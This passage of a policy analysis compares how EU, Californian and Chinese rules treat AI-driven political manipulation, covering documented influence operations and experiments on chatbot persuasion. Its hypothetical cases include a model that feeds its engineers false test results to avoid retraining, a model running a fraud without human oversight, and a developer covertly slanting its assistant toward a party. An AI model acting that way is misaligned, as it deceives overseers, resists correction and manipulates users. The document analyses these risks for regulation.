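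SB 243, which the governor signed two weeks after SB 53, covers companion chatbots. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119* (2026) summarises the duties SB 243 imposes. An operator must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

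The legislators behind SB 243 knew about the legal risk but went ahead with the bill. *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (Daily Journal, 2025) reported that when SB 243 passed an Assembly committee by 7 votes to 0 in July 2025, several legislators with technology bills under consideration acknowledged that their measures might face tough challenges in federal court.

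California went further in 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, whose main duties begin in July 2027. The April version of the bill would have required operators to stop chatbots from flattering children so much that it impaired their "autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice", which is close to an ordinary definition of manipulation. It would also have required annual risk assessments, with independent audits sent confidentially to the Attorney General. According to FIRE's *California’s new chatbot law has a free speech problem*, the enacted law restricts both "excessive praise or flattery" and claims to have a special understanding of a child. FIRE asks how a developer would know when praise becomes excessive, and cites the 2011 Supreme Court ruling that struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors.

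The industry has made a similar complaint about "dark patterns", interface designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make. NetChoice (2026), a trade group for internet companies, argued to the Ninth Circuit that California's restriction on dark patterns in a children's privacy law is unconstitutionally vague. Manipulation will be even harder for judges to identify in a conversation if they struggle to identify it in the design of a button.

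Texas took a different approach in HB 149, its 2025 AI act, which took effect in January 2026. The act prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to incite or encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. The requirement of intent makes the clause easier to defend, since the First Amendment gives little protection to speech that deliberately incites imminent crime. It also narrows the clause, which would not cover a chatbot that covertly persuaded a million Texans to vote for one candidate.

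Fraud and consumer-protection laws are easier to defend under the First Amendment. If a company's chatbot lies about a fee to make a sale, the company usually can't defend itself by citing Alvarez. These laws hold up because they involve a transaction and a false statement that a court can check. Personal-injury claims are less certain. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* describes a Ninth Circuit decision that protected the publisher of a mushroom guide after two readers relied on it and needed liver transplants. One tracker now counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, so courts will soon have many chances to decide whether to treat chatbots like that book.

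Legislators therefore have the most room to protect children, require factual disclosures or target fraud and crime, and the least to regulate the political persuasion of adults, where the EU's concern with manipulation is strongest. SB 243 and HB 149 are evidence that legislators were willing to take a constitutional risk, but weaker evidence that courts would let them regulate mass persuasion.

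### Why legislators probably left it out

The timing is evidence against the First Amendment as the original reason for the omission. SB 1047, from which SB 53 took most of its list of harms, already centred on mass casualties and economic damage in June 2024. By then a federal judge had refused to block AB 587, and the Ninth Circuit had not yet reversed him. Legislators were not avoiding the regulation of speech in general, since they passed both election deepfake laws in the same session. Governor Newsom signed those laws in the month he vetoed SB 1047.

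Legislators may still have been avoiding a First Amendment challenge to this bill. They might have left the constitutional risk to separate deepfake bills so that a lawsuit over election videos couldn't delay rules on biological weapons. However, Californian courts normally keep the valid parts of a law that contains a severability clause, which asks them to do so, so legislators could have put manipulation in its own section and accepted that a court might strike it down.

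The tradition of worrying about catastrophic AI risk explains the list more directly. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047 and campaigns on the most extreme dangers of AI. The staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in 2024 that the bill would forbid the use of models only in extreme cases. A bill written for such cases will naturally list weapons and cyberattacks, and it can leave out persuasion without anyone deciding to exclude it.

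The veto better explains why the list didn't grow. In a hearing recorded by CalMatters, Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 by recalling the veto and the expert group that followed it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) describes the result as a pared-back successor to a bill vetoed amid industry opposition. After the veto, Wiener had good reason not to add a new, disputed category of harm. But Newsom objected to which models and uses the bill covered, so it is an inference that the veto discouraged anyone from adding manipulation.

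Industry support probably also contributed to the omission. Senator Scott Wiener's office said that SB 53 would turn AI companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. A bill built on existing practice tends to cover the risks that companies already agree to manage, and in April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks tracked by its main safety framework. No public evidence shows that a company threatened to oppose SB 53 over manipulation, and Anthropic announced its support only after the bill's list of risks was largely settled.

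Difficulty of measurement is the weakest of these explanations on its own, because legislators included loss of control, which is also hard to measure. But they could at least describe what a loss of control would look like and tie it to a number of deaths. A distorted election would have needed a different threshold, and nobody had proposed one.

The First Amendment most plausibly mattered in 2025, when adding manipulation would have required a deliberate choice. By then X Corp. and the first ruling in Kohls were public, and *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the industry group Chamber of Progress, had already called the earlier bill an unconstitutional prior restraint (a restriction on speech before publication). A manipulation clause would have given opponents a second, stronger constitutional argument. The September 2025 staff analysis of SB 53 doesn't mention the First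 Amendment, but this is weak evidence either way, because staff had little reason to discuss a free-speech problem that the bill already avoided, intentionally or not.

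## Whose influence each regime fears: one campaign under three sets of rules

Suppose a political consultancy buys access to a frontier model and uses it to hold private conversations with five million voters in the month before an election. The consultancy gives the model each voter's age, address and past donations. The model argues for one candidate, adapting to each voter's replies, and never discloses that it is an AI. The model's developer has signed the EU Code and is subject to SB 53's heavier duties, but it doesn't know what its customer is planning.

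American campaigns already do something similar on a smaller scale. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that Vector Political, a Democratic firm, sent more than three million texts during the 2026 election cycle, leading to over 35,000 conversations between voters and its AI agents. Some campaigns tell voters they are texting with a chatbot, but most states don't require them to.

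A congressional campaign in West Virginia texted 23,000 people, and about 400 had a conversation with its agent. At that rate, the consultancy would have to text nearly 290 million people, more than the US electorate, to reach five million conversations. A company whose chatbot millions of people already use would not need to find them by text.

### Who owes what, and when

In the EU, the developer must do most of its work before the consultancy becomes a customer. It has to write manipulation scenarios, test the model, set risk tiers and report to the AI Office. During the campaign, it must keep monitoring the model and might notice thousands of similar political conversations coming from one account. After the vote, it has to report a serious incident only if the campaign caused a harm on the Act's list, such as a breach of fundamental-rights law.

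The consultancy breaks a simpler rule with its first message. Article 50 of the AI Act requires suppliers of systems that talk directly to people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since August 2026, regardless of the model's size. The Act also lists systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, but in July 2026 lawmakers delayed the duties for systems on that list.

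In California, SB 53 requires the developer to publish a safety framework and a report on the model, but neither has to mention persuasion. The report must, however, include any general restrictions on how customers may use the model, such as Anthropic's ban on using its Claude models to run deceptive political campaigns. SB 53 doesn't oblige a developer to enforce such a ban, and its rule against misleading statements applies only to statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework.

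SB 53 adds no duties during or after the campaign. California's older bot law might apply to the consultancy, but it covers bots on public websites and apps, so it may not cover ordinary text messages.

The example fits China less well because citizens there directly elect only the lowest levels of people's congress, and the Communist Party controls nominations in practice. A closer equivalent would be a private group trying to turn five million people against a new property tax. The developer would need to have filed its public service, and the group would have to register its own app. The deep-synthesis rules would require a label telling people they were talking to a machine.

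Once the campaign was under way, the Interim Measures would require the provider to act against the unlawful use, keep records and report it. Officials could also demand a new security assessment under the 2018 provisions, translated in DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018). Provincial officials who saw a major risk to social order could bring in experts and inspect the company.

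### A foreign government runs the campaign

If a foreign intelligence service replaces the consultancy, the developer's duties under the EU Code stay the same, and a careful developer would already have included a hostile state in its scenarios. The EU's rules on political advertising add a restriction by barring firms from selling such advertising to most sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before a vote.

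SB 53 still requires nothing when the campaign is foreign. US federal law bans foreign nationals from spending money on American elections, but it doesn't require developers to test their models for this use. China's voluntary safety framework warns about such campaigns as "cognitive warfare". A Chinese provider's duties would not change, but the CAC could have a foreign service blocked.

Russian operatives ran a campaign of this kind shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes two fake videos about a Democratic Senate candidate, probably made with AI. Researchers attributed them to a group called Storm-1516. Fifteen suspected bots shared the post at once, and about 12 hours later three accounts with large followings spread one of the videos. One video had about 857,000 views within 24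 hours.

View counts may miss part of the effect. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated falsehoods from the video. Someone who distrusted an anonymous account on X might believe the same claim from an assistant they use every day. The Russian operatives would then have gained a new audience without running the assistant themselves.

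Other foreign operations were much less successful. Accounts linked to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese network, posed as American voters before the same elections. In the Associated Press' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026), the Clemson University researcher Darren Linvill saw no chance that the network would sway any real political debate, but thought it was more effective at harassing Chinese people abroad into silence.

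### The campaign becomes a fraud

Now suppose the conversations persuade each of the five million voters to give $250 to a fake campaign fund, for a total of $1.25 billion. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes this fraud if people direct the model throughout, but covers it as theft by false pretense if the model runs it with no meaningful human oversight, even though the voters lose the same amount either way.

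Even the second case may not count, because the act requires a single incident and a court could treat the payments as five million separate thefts. If the fraud did count, the developer would have to include the risk in its assessment before release and report the theft within 15 days.

In the EU, the rules are easier to apply when the campaign tries to defraud people rather than sway their votes. Significant financial harm helps bring the system under the AI Act's ban on manipulation, and serious harm to property can be a reportable incident. The developer must assess the risk whether or not people direct the model. A model that started the fraud against its user's wishes would also raise the risk of loss of control.

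Chinese providers would have to act against the fraud as an unlawful use of their service, whoever directed it. The amount stolen would not affect whether the service needed a filing.

### The message is true

The consultancy might instead use only accurate statements about the candidate's record. The EU definition can still apply, but the developer would find it harder to say what the campaign had distorted.

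In California, accurate messages could help the consultancy avoid the bot law, because it would not be deceiving anyone about their content. SB 53 doesn't apply either way. In China, the public-opinion test doesn't depend on whether a message is true, and accurate information about a local scandal might worry officials more than an implausible lie.

Covert campaigns do use true material. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators who posed as Americans and posted complaints that data centres were raising electricity bills, with links to real news stories. OpenAI thought the operators probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. The campaign stayed on one platform, and most of its posts got little or no visible response.

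A Russian operation promoted a fake think tank and used real scholars' work to appear credible. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that 34 of the 36 academic articles OpenAI checked on the think tank's website had come from elsewhere on the internet. The operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. A fact-checker could approve many of the think tank's articles and still miss the deception about who was publishing them and why.

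### The model targets its developer's staff

In the next version, the model deceives its own engineers instead of voters, giving them false test results so that they postpone retraining it. SB 53's duty to report deception of a developer would probably apply. The duty would not apply if the model argued openly and honestly against retraining, because the act requires "deceptive techniques".

The EU Code covers this mainly as a loss of control, and names deception as one of the causes. An engineer who can approve a release might also count as a high-stakes decision-maker, which would make it harmful manipulation too. But the Code has no separate deadline for reporting that a model deceived its developer, and the Interim Measures don't apply while the model remains inside the company. California therefore has the most specific reporting duty of the three.

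### The home government runs the campaign

If the government holding the election is also manipulating voters, the answer depends much more on exemptions. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A governing party can't easily call its own re-election a matter of national security, but a security service might claim that it was protecting the country from an extremist party. If that claim held, the Act's ban on manipulation and its disclosure duty would not apply to the service's system. National constitutional and electoral law would still apply, but voters would have to find out about the campaign before they could invoke it.

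The exclusion refers to systems, while the Code's duties fall on companies that put models on the market. If a defence ministry bought the same model as everyone else, the developer would already have assessed it for manipulation. A model built for the ministry and sold to no one else would probably escape that assessment.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". This makes no difference to a persuasion campaign, which doesn't count as a catastrophic risk whoever runs it. The exclusion could matter if a federal agency used a frontier model in a lawful cyber operation that caused $2 billion of damage. It doesn't cover unlawful federal activity, California's own agencies or foreign governments.

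Other US law puts some limits on government persuasion. Congress regularly bars federal agencies from spending public money on unauthorised "publicity or propaganda". The First Amendment limits it less, because it mainly restricts what the government can do to other people's speech and leaves officials largely free to promote their own views.

The Chinese measures don't need an exemption for the government. They exclude technology that provides no service to the public, so they would probably not apply to a police unit running a model on its own computers to write social media posts. In practice, platforms' duty to promote "mainstream value orientations" also requires them to help the authorities guide opinion. A provider could therefore have to stop a private campaign against a tax while giving prominence to the official campaign for it.

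OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked the model to edit reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. The reports referred to hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models that the operators ran locally. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister, but the campaign apparently went ahead without it. It achieved very little, and by late November 2025 none of its videos on one YouTube channel had more than four views.

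Iranian state bodies also targeted their own public. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes three accounts that used Claude to plan what their operators called a "soft war" over opinion in Iran and abroad. Channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guards spread some of the material to Persian speakers in Iran.

### What changes the answer

The table covers duties under the frontier or AI-specific rules. Other laws, such as those on fraud and election spending, may still apply.

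| Version of the campaign | EU Code of Practice | Chinese AI rules | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A consultancy hides that it is using an AI | Developer assesses manipulation before release and monitors afterwards | Filing before launch, labels, action against unlawful use | No duty |
| A foreign government runs it | Same | Same, and the CAC can have foreign services blocked | No duty |
| The home government runs it | Same for a model on general sale; a security service's own system may be exempt | Internal use probably not covered; platforms must promote official values | No duty |
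| Fraud of $1.25 billion, directed by people | Same, and a report if serious property harm follows | Provider acts against the fraud | No duty |
| The same fraud, run by the model alone | Same, and possibly loss of control | Same as above | Assessment before release and a report within 15 days, if it is a single incident |
| The message is true | Still covered if it distorts beliefs or behaviour | Same as the first version | No duty |
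| The model deceives its developer's staff | Assessed mainly as loss of control | Interim Measures don't apply before public release | Report within 15 days, if catastrophic risk is materially higher |

In the EU, the changes make little difference before release because the developer assesses what its model could enable rather than what one customer does with it. The manipulator's identity matters mainly when a government can invoke national security. In California, the outcome depends almost entirely on the kind of loss and whether the model acted without human direction. SB 53 focuses more on models acting on their own than on people using them to influence others. The Chinese rules focus mostly on people who organise or speak without official approval, so the manipulator's relationship to the state matters more than whether the message is true.

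### Do the rules exempt the strongest manipulator?

Critics could argue that each regime exempts the actor best placed to manipulate at scale, its own government. Testing this claim requires knowing who is best placed, and the documented operations suggest that an existing audience matters more than access to AI.

The clearest evidence comes from Rybar, a pro-Russian network. A ChatGPT user linked to it generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827. The tweets weren't identical, so differences in their content may account for some of the gap.

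In another case, Anthropic removed an account behind a commercial platform that had loaded millions of Malaysian voter records and used them to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Its operators, whom Anthropic linked to an Istanbul technology company, managed about 1,000 fake X accounts and sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. The Breakout Scale rates influence operations from one to six by how far they spread. Anthropic placed this one in Category Two because it had used several platforms but showed no sign of reaching authentic communities.

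The 2026 midterms showed a similar gap between how much inauthentic accounts posted and how often their posts were seen. According to UA.News' *Fake bots targeted candidates in five U.S. states* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times report, the monitoring company Cyabra estimated that about one in nine posts on six races showed signs of inauthentic activity. Yet real users received 99.8% of the views on X.

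These findings probably understate what governments can do, because AI companies see only the operations that use their own models and may stop some of them before they reach an audience. Developers may have no record of a police force that runs an open model on its own computers. Still, the findings suggest that the strongest manipulators would be those that already have people's attention, including governments, large platforms and AI companies.

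The charge is strongest against China, where officials control the filing system and platforms must help promote official values. It is partly right about the EU, because the security exemption could protect the most secretive part of a government, though not its ordinary election campaign. It is wrong about the reason for California's gap. SB 53 doesn't cover mass persuasion by anyone, so a government influence campaign would not count even if the federal exclusion were removed.

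An AI developer may be as well placed as a government to run an influence campaign. Suppose a company quietly adjusted its own assistant, which has 200 million users, to favour the party that promised it lighter regulation. The EU Code's definition of model use includes use by the company that signed the Code, so the company would have to assess the risk of its own manipulation. It could play down the danger, but outside evaluators and the AI Office would have some chance of noticing. Chinese officials would examine the assistant's political answers before launch, but would not measure how many users' minds they changed. SB 53 would not require the company to tell anyone what it had done.

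## How strongly does AI persuade, and does that add up to large-scale harm?

Most documented influence campaigns had small audiences, so they provide little evidence of how a persuasive AI affects voters who talk to it. Researchers have tested this in experiments with tens of thousands of people. A conversation of about ten minutes can move political opinions by several points on a 100-point scale, and recent models do this better than skilled human persuaders. But most of the effect fades within months, and it is unclear how many voters would have such a conversation if nobody paid them to.

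### Experiments on opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far. In them, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, which argued for a position the researchers had chosen. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Afterwards, participants agreed with the model's position about 9 points more than a control group did. OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

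People seem harder to persuade about candidates than about policies. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans chat with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that three rounds of messages raised support for the model's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of this increase remained a month later.

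David Rand, one of the researchers, told *Scientific American* that this was "not a huge effect", but it is large by the standards of campaigning. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) puts that at roughly four times the effect of an average political advertisement.

The researchers found similar effects around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effects reached 10 points or more. Voters had probably thought less about psychedelics than about Trump, so new information may have changed their minds more easily. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), so the results don't depend on hiding the AI's purpose.

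Neither study compared the models with skilled human persuaders, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) did. The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants chatted with either a person or a model without being told which. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9.

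The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours, using a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The models still beat these debaters by 4.1 points.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted their participants again, five to ten months after most of the conversations on political issues. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The follow-up was not part of the original plan, but it covers a much longer period than the one-month studies.

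### Experiments on behaviour

Participants can move a slider on a survey without giving anything up, so the same team also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by less than 7 pence. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on donations.

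*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI conversations raised the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. However, it found no evidence of a correlation between a conversation's effect on attitudes and its effect on behaviour. A model that moves opinions on rent control by ten points might therefore bring fewer people to a tenants' meeting than one that barely changes opinions. This makes it risky to estimate effects on votes from any of the opinion results.

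### What makes a model persuasive

A model's persuasiveness rises with the number of factual claims it makes. In the comparison with experts, the AI wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while a debater needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and were no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters.

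The 2025 experiments are consistent with this. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight persuasion strategies, and the most effective was to provide facts and evidence. Two techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than just telling the models to be persuasive: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and personal stories.

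The table compares the main things a developer or campaign could change, based on the same experiments. "Post-training" is further training, after a model has learned from its initial mass of text, that shapes how it responds. A "reward model" is a second model that predicts which of several draft replies will change the person's mind most.

| Change | Gain in persuasion, in points | Does it require a frontier model? |
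|---|---|---|
| Ten times more training compute | 1.6 | Yes, at the top of the range |
| A developer's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 | Usually, since only the developer can retrain a closed model in this way |
| A reward model to choose replies | 2.3 for open models, 0.6 for commercial ones | Not to write the replies |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 more than a bare instruction to persuade | No, though the most persuasive models gained most |
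| Personalising the arguments | 0.4 | No |

The EU's case for listing manipulation partly depends on the last column, because a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The evidence that manipulation meets this requirement is mixed. When the researchers gave open models the same post-training, larger ones were reliably more persuasive. Among models that commercial developers had post-trained in their own ways, size made no clear difference.

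The result for Llama 3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, is the most awkward for the EU. The researchers estimate that training it took about 7.5 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thirteenth of the EU threshold. Its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9 when a reward model chose the best of at least twelve draft replies, matching or exceeding the effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, whose estimated training compute is well above the threshold. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can write highly persuasive messages when a large one selects them, but not whether a small model could also do the selecting.

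Newer models seem to be more persuasive. In early 2025, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues) found that two Anthropic models were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. A year later, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* found that seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Differences in the issues and instructions used may account for some of the change. The comparison with debaters tested only leading commercial models, so nobody yet knows whether a cheap model would also have beaten the world champions.

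People worry about personalisation more than the results justify. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 for ten minutes. In some debates, the opponent knew the participant's age, gender, education and politics. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81% higher than in debates with a human opponent who didn't have it.

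The paper originally concluded that GPT-4 was also significantly more persuasive with the information than without it. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) withdrew that conclusion because of a calculation error. The estimated difference still favours personalisation, but it could easily be due to chance. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It also found no clear benefit from interaction, whereas the much larger UK experiments did.

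These studies mostly gave the model a few demographic facts or a short statement of the person's views. None tested an assistant that had helped someone with their finances, health and marriage for two years, which would have far more information about that person.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Models tend to become less accurate as they become more persuasive. In the UK experiments, 81% of claims were accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that an AI with the most persuasive combination of settings would shift opinions by about 16 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

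False claims do not seem to cause the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one large model to use made-up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. A plausible explanation is that a model pushed to produce many facts soon runs out of good ones. In the comparison with experts, how often a persuader made false claims was almost unrelated to whether participants thought it had lied.

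Even a perfect fact-checking filter could therefore leave much of a model's persuasive power intact. Accuracy may also vary by party. Lin and colleagues ran election experiments in three countries. In all three, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing ones, even though both had been told to stick to the facts.

### From one conversation to an election

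Researchers pay people to take part in the experiments, but a campaign has to win voters' attention from everything else on their phones before it can change their minds. Chen and colleagues tested how hard this is by advertising conversations with a political chatbot on Meta's platforms. Even when they offered people a dollar to take part, only 73 of the 8,253 who saw the advertisement (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages.

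They calculated that the same advertisement, shown to 130 million American adults, would lead to about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 extra votes. This assumes that weeks later, 5% of the people who had a conversation would still side with the campaign because of it. The 5% comes from an experiment about college fees for undocumented immigrants, in which the effect fell from about 13 points to 5 in five weeks.

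A similar calculation can use the smaller effects that Lin and colleagues found for candidates. Suppose 10 million people vote and one side wins by one percentage point, or 100,000 votes. The losing side ran an AI campaign, and the calculation assumes the following:

- The campaign's invitation reaches five million voters.
- 0.9% of them have a conversation, which makes 45,000 people.
- Each conversation raises support for the candidate by 3 points, and a third of that, 1 point, lasts until election day.
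- One point on the preference scale means that one person in a hundred changes sides.
- Everyone votes, and the rival campaign does not respond.

On these assumptions, 450 people switch. Each switch moves a vote from one side to the other, so the gap shrinks by 900 votes, less than 1% of what the campaign needed.

The share of people who engage is one of the weakest assumptions, because it comes from one small advertising test by a university. The lasting effect is also doubtful. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video advertisement's effect in a survey would carry over to real viewers on YouTube, and the median answer was 14%. The low estimate in the table assumes that the same share of the chatbot's effect carries over, and the high estimate uses the 5 points from the college-fees experiment.

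| Share of the five million who have a conversation | Low estimate (0.14 points last) | Middle estimate (1 point lasts) | High estimate (5 points last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 126 votes | 900 votes | 4,500 votes |
| 10% | 1,400 votes | 10,000 votes | 50,000 votes |
| 50% | 7,000 votes | 50,000 votes | 250,000 votes |
| 100% | 14,000 votes | 100,000 votes | 500,000 votes |

The figures show how far the winner's lead of 100,000 votes would shrink. An ordinary advertising campaign would not close it, even on the high estimate. If half of the five million already used the same assistant and discussed the election with it, the outcome would depend on how much of the effect lasts. The consultancy imagined earlier, which held five million conversations, would produce a tie on the middle estimate. A lead of 5,000 votes would be much easier to overturn.

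The table still relies on assumptions that favor a large effect. A voter who moves from 20 to 23 on a scale from Trump to Harris will almost certainly still vote for Trump, so a one-point shift may change far fewer than one vote in a hundred. If the other side runs an equally good chatbot, the two effects could largely cancel out. However, the calculation could also miss some of the effect, because it counts only one conversation per voter and ignores anyone the campaign persuades to stay at home.

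Cost estimates are just as sensitive to assumptions. Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements. They assumed that the chatbot would work as well in real life as in the survey, but that advertisements would keep only 1% of their effect, the lowest of the experts' estimates. At the experts' median estimate of 14%, advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

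### Why sceptics expect little change

Political scientists have good reason to doubt that a new medium will transform elections. Chen and colleagues cite a review of 49 field experiments that found campaign contact had minimal effects on how people voted in general elections. Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Nyhan, Pan and colleagues expect AI mostly to reinforce existing habits, because most people will keep consuming little political news.

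Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that researchers have focused too much on how persuasive a message is per person. Tappin also worked on the large UK experiments, so this criticism comes from within the field. A moderately persuasive video that ten million people watch will usually have a larger total effect than a highly persuasive conversation with ten thousand.

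The participants in these experiments may also be unusual. They had joined online survey panels and agreed to take part. People who would refuse a political chat might react differently. Chen and colleagues noticed that people recruited through advertisements seemed less persuadable or less willing to engage than those from a survey panel. In the 2025 experiments, though, participants could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee but continued for seven on average, which suggests that they had some interest in the conversations.

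No published study appears to have shown that AI changed the result of an election between 2024 and 2026. In the 2026 midterm races that Cyabra monitored, real users received nearly all the views. Concern is much easier to document. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't panic yet* cites a survey in eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about fake AI content, and another in which 79% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about the manipulation of public opinion. These surveys don't measure whether AI changed anyone's vote.

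The lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that AI had no effect. If chatbots had moved one voter in 200 towards a candidate, analysts would struggle to separate this from the effects of the economy, a televised debate or bad weather. They would also need records of private conversations that only the AI companies hold. The absence of a proven case is stronger evidence against a large effect, because pollsters and political scientists would probably have noticed if AI had moved 5% of voters in one direction.

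### Slow, repeated and coordinated influence

Exposure is a much smaller obstacle for an assistant that people already use. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, and they cite research suggesting these exchanges can shift political views. A company that built a slight preference for one party into such an assistant would not need to advertise. Its rivals could not easily respond, because they would not see the conversations.

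It's hard to predict how the effects of repeated conversations would add up. Suppose a voter has one conversation each month that moves them by 3 points, and a third of the accumulated effect survives to the next month. The total would level off at about 4.5 points. But real opinions do not seem to fade at such a steady rate. If they did, almost none of the original effect would have remained in the follow-up after five to ten months, but 14% did. Some of the effect apparently lasts, and regular conversations with the same assistant might add to it. No long-term experiment has tested this yet.

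The experiments used strangers, but people might come to trust an assistant more as they get to know it. Friends and doctors already have that trust, though, and may be more persuasive than any debater the researchers recruited.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes a different danger, in which many AI agents work together and imitate how people behave in groups. Suppose 300 agents join a town's online forums a year before a vote on a new refugee centre. They chat about football and lost cats, and gradually begin to mention crime near the site. Nobody has a long conversation with an AI, but residents come to believe that most of their neighbours oppose the centre, and some who supported it stop saying so.

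A persuasion experiment with one person and one chatbot would miss the effect of a swarm of AI accounts. The measured effect of each comment might be close to zero, while the false impression of a majority changes how people speak and vote. The swarm also partly solves the problem of reaching people, because it posts where they already talk.

The argument is plausible but mostly a forecast, and the paper says that the impact of swarms "is not predetermined". Most of the operations described in the previous section failed to attract an audience, although older networks often posted crude, repetitive material that a good model would not produce. Platforms can also look for coordinated behaviour without judging whether any single post is persuasive. A swarm is easier to stop than a slanted assistant in this respect, because it has to act where other people can observe it.

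### What the evidence supports in each set of rules

The evidence best supports the EU Code's emphasis on multi-turn conversations, and gives much less support to its emphasis on personalised targeting, at least for the simple kind that researchers have tested. The claim that persuasion is specific to frontier models is partly right today, but it could quickly become less accurate as cheaper models improve and developers learn to train them for persuasion.

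Exposure also affects which of the Code's scenarios deserve most attention. A consultancy that buys access to a model still has to find people willing to talk to it, and the calculation suggests that the consultancy will usually fail. A developer whose own assistant has 200 million users already has an audience. The AI Office should therefore look more closely at how a company might slant its own product than at what a small political firm could do with it.

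None of the experiments shows how much of this influence is manipulation in the Code's sense. The researchers told the models to use methods ranging from presenting facts and evidence to telling stories and building rapport, all of which a campaigner could use honestly or dishonestly. Some participants who changed their minds may have understood the issue better afterwards, while others were misled by false claims. A regulator can't work out from a 9-point average shift how many participants were in each group.

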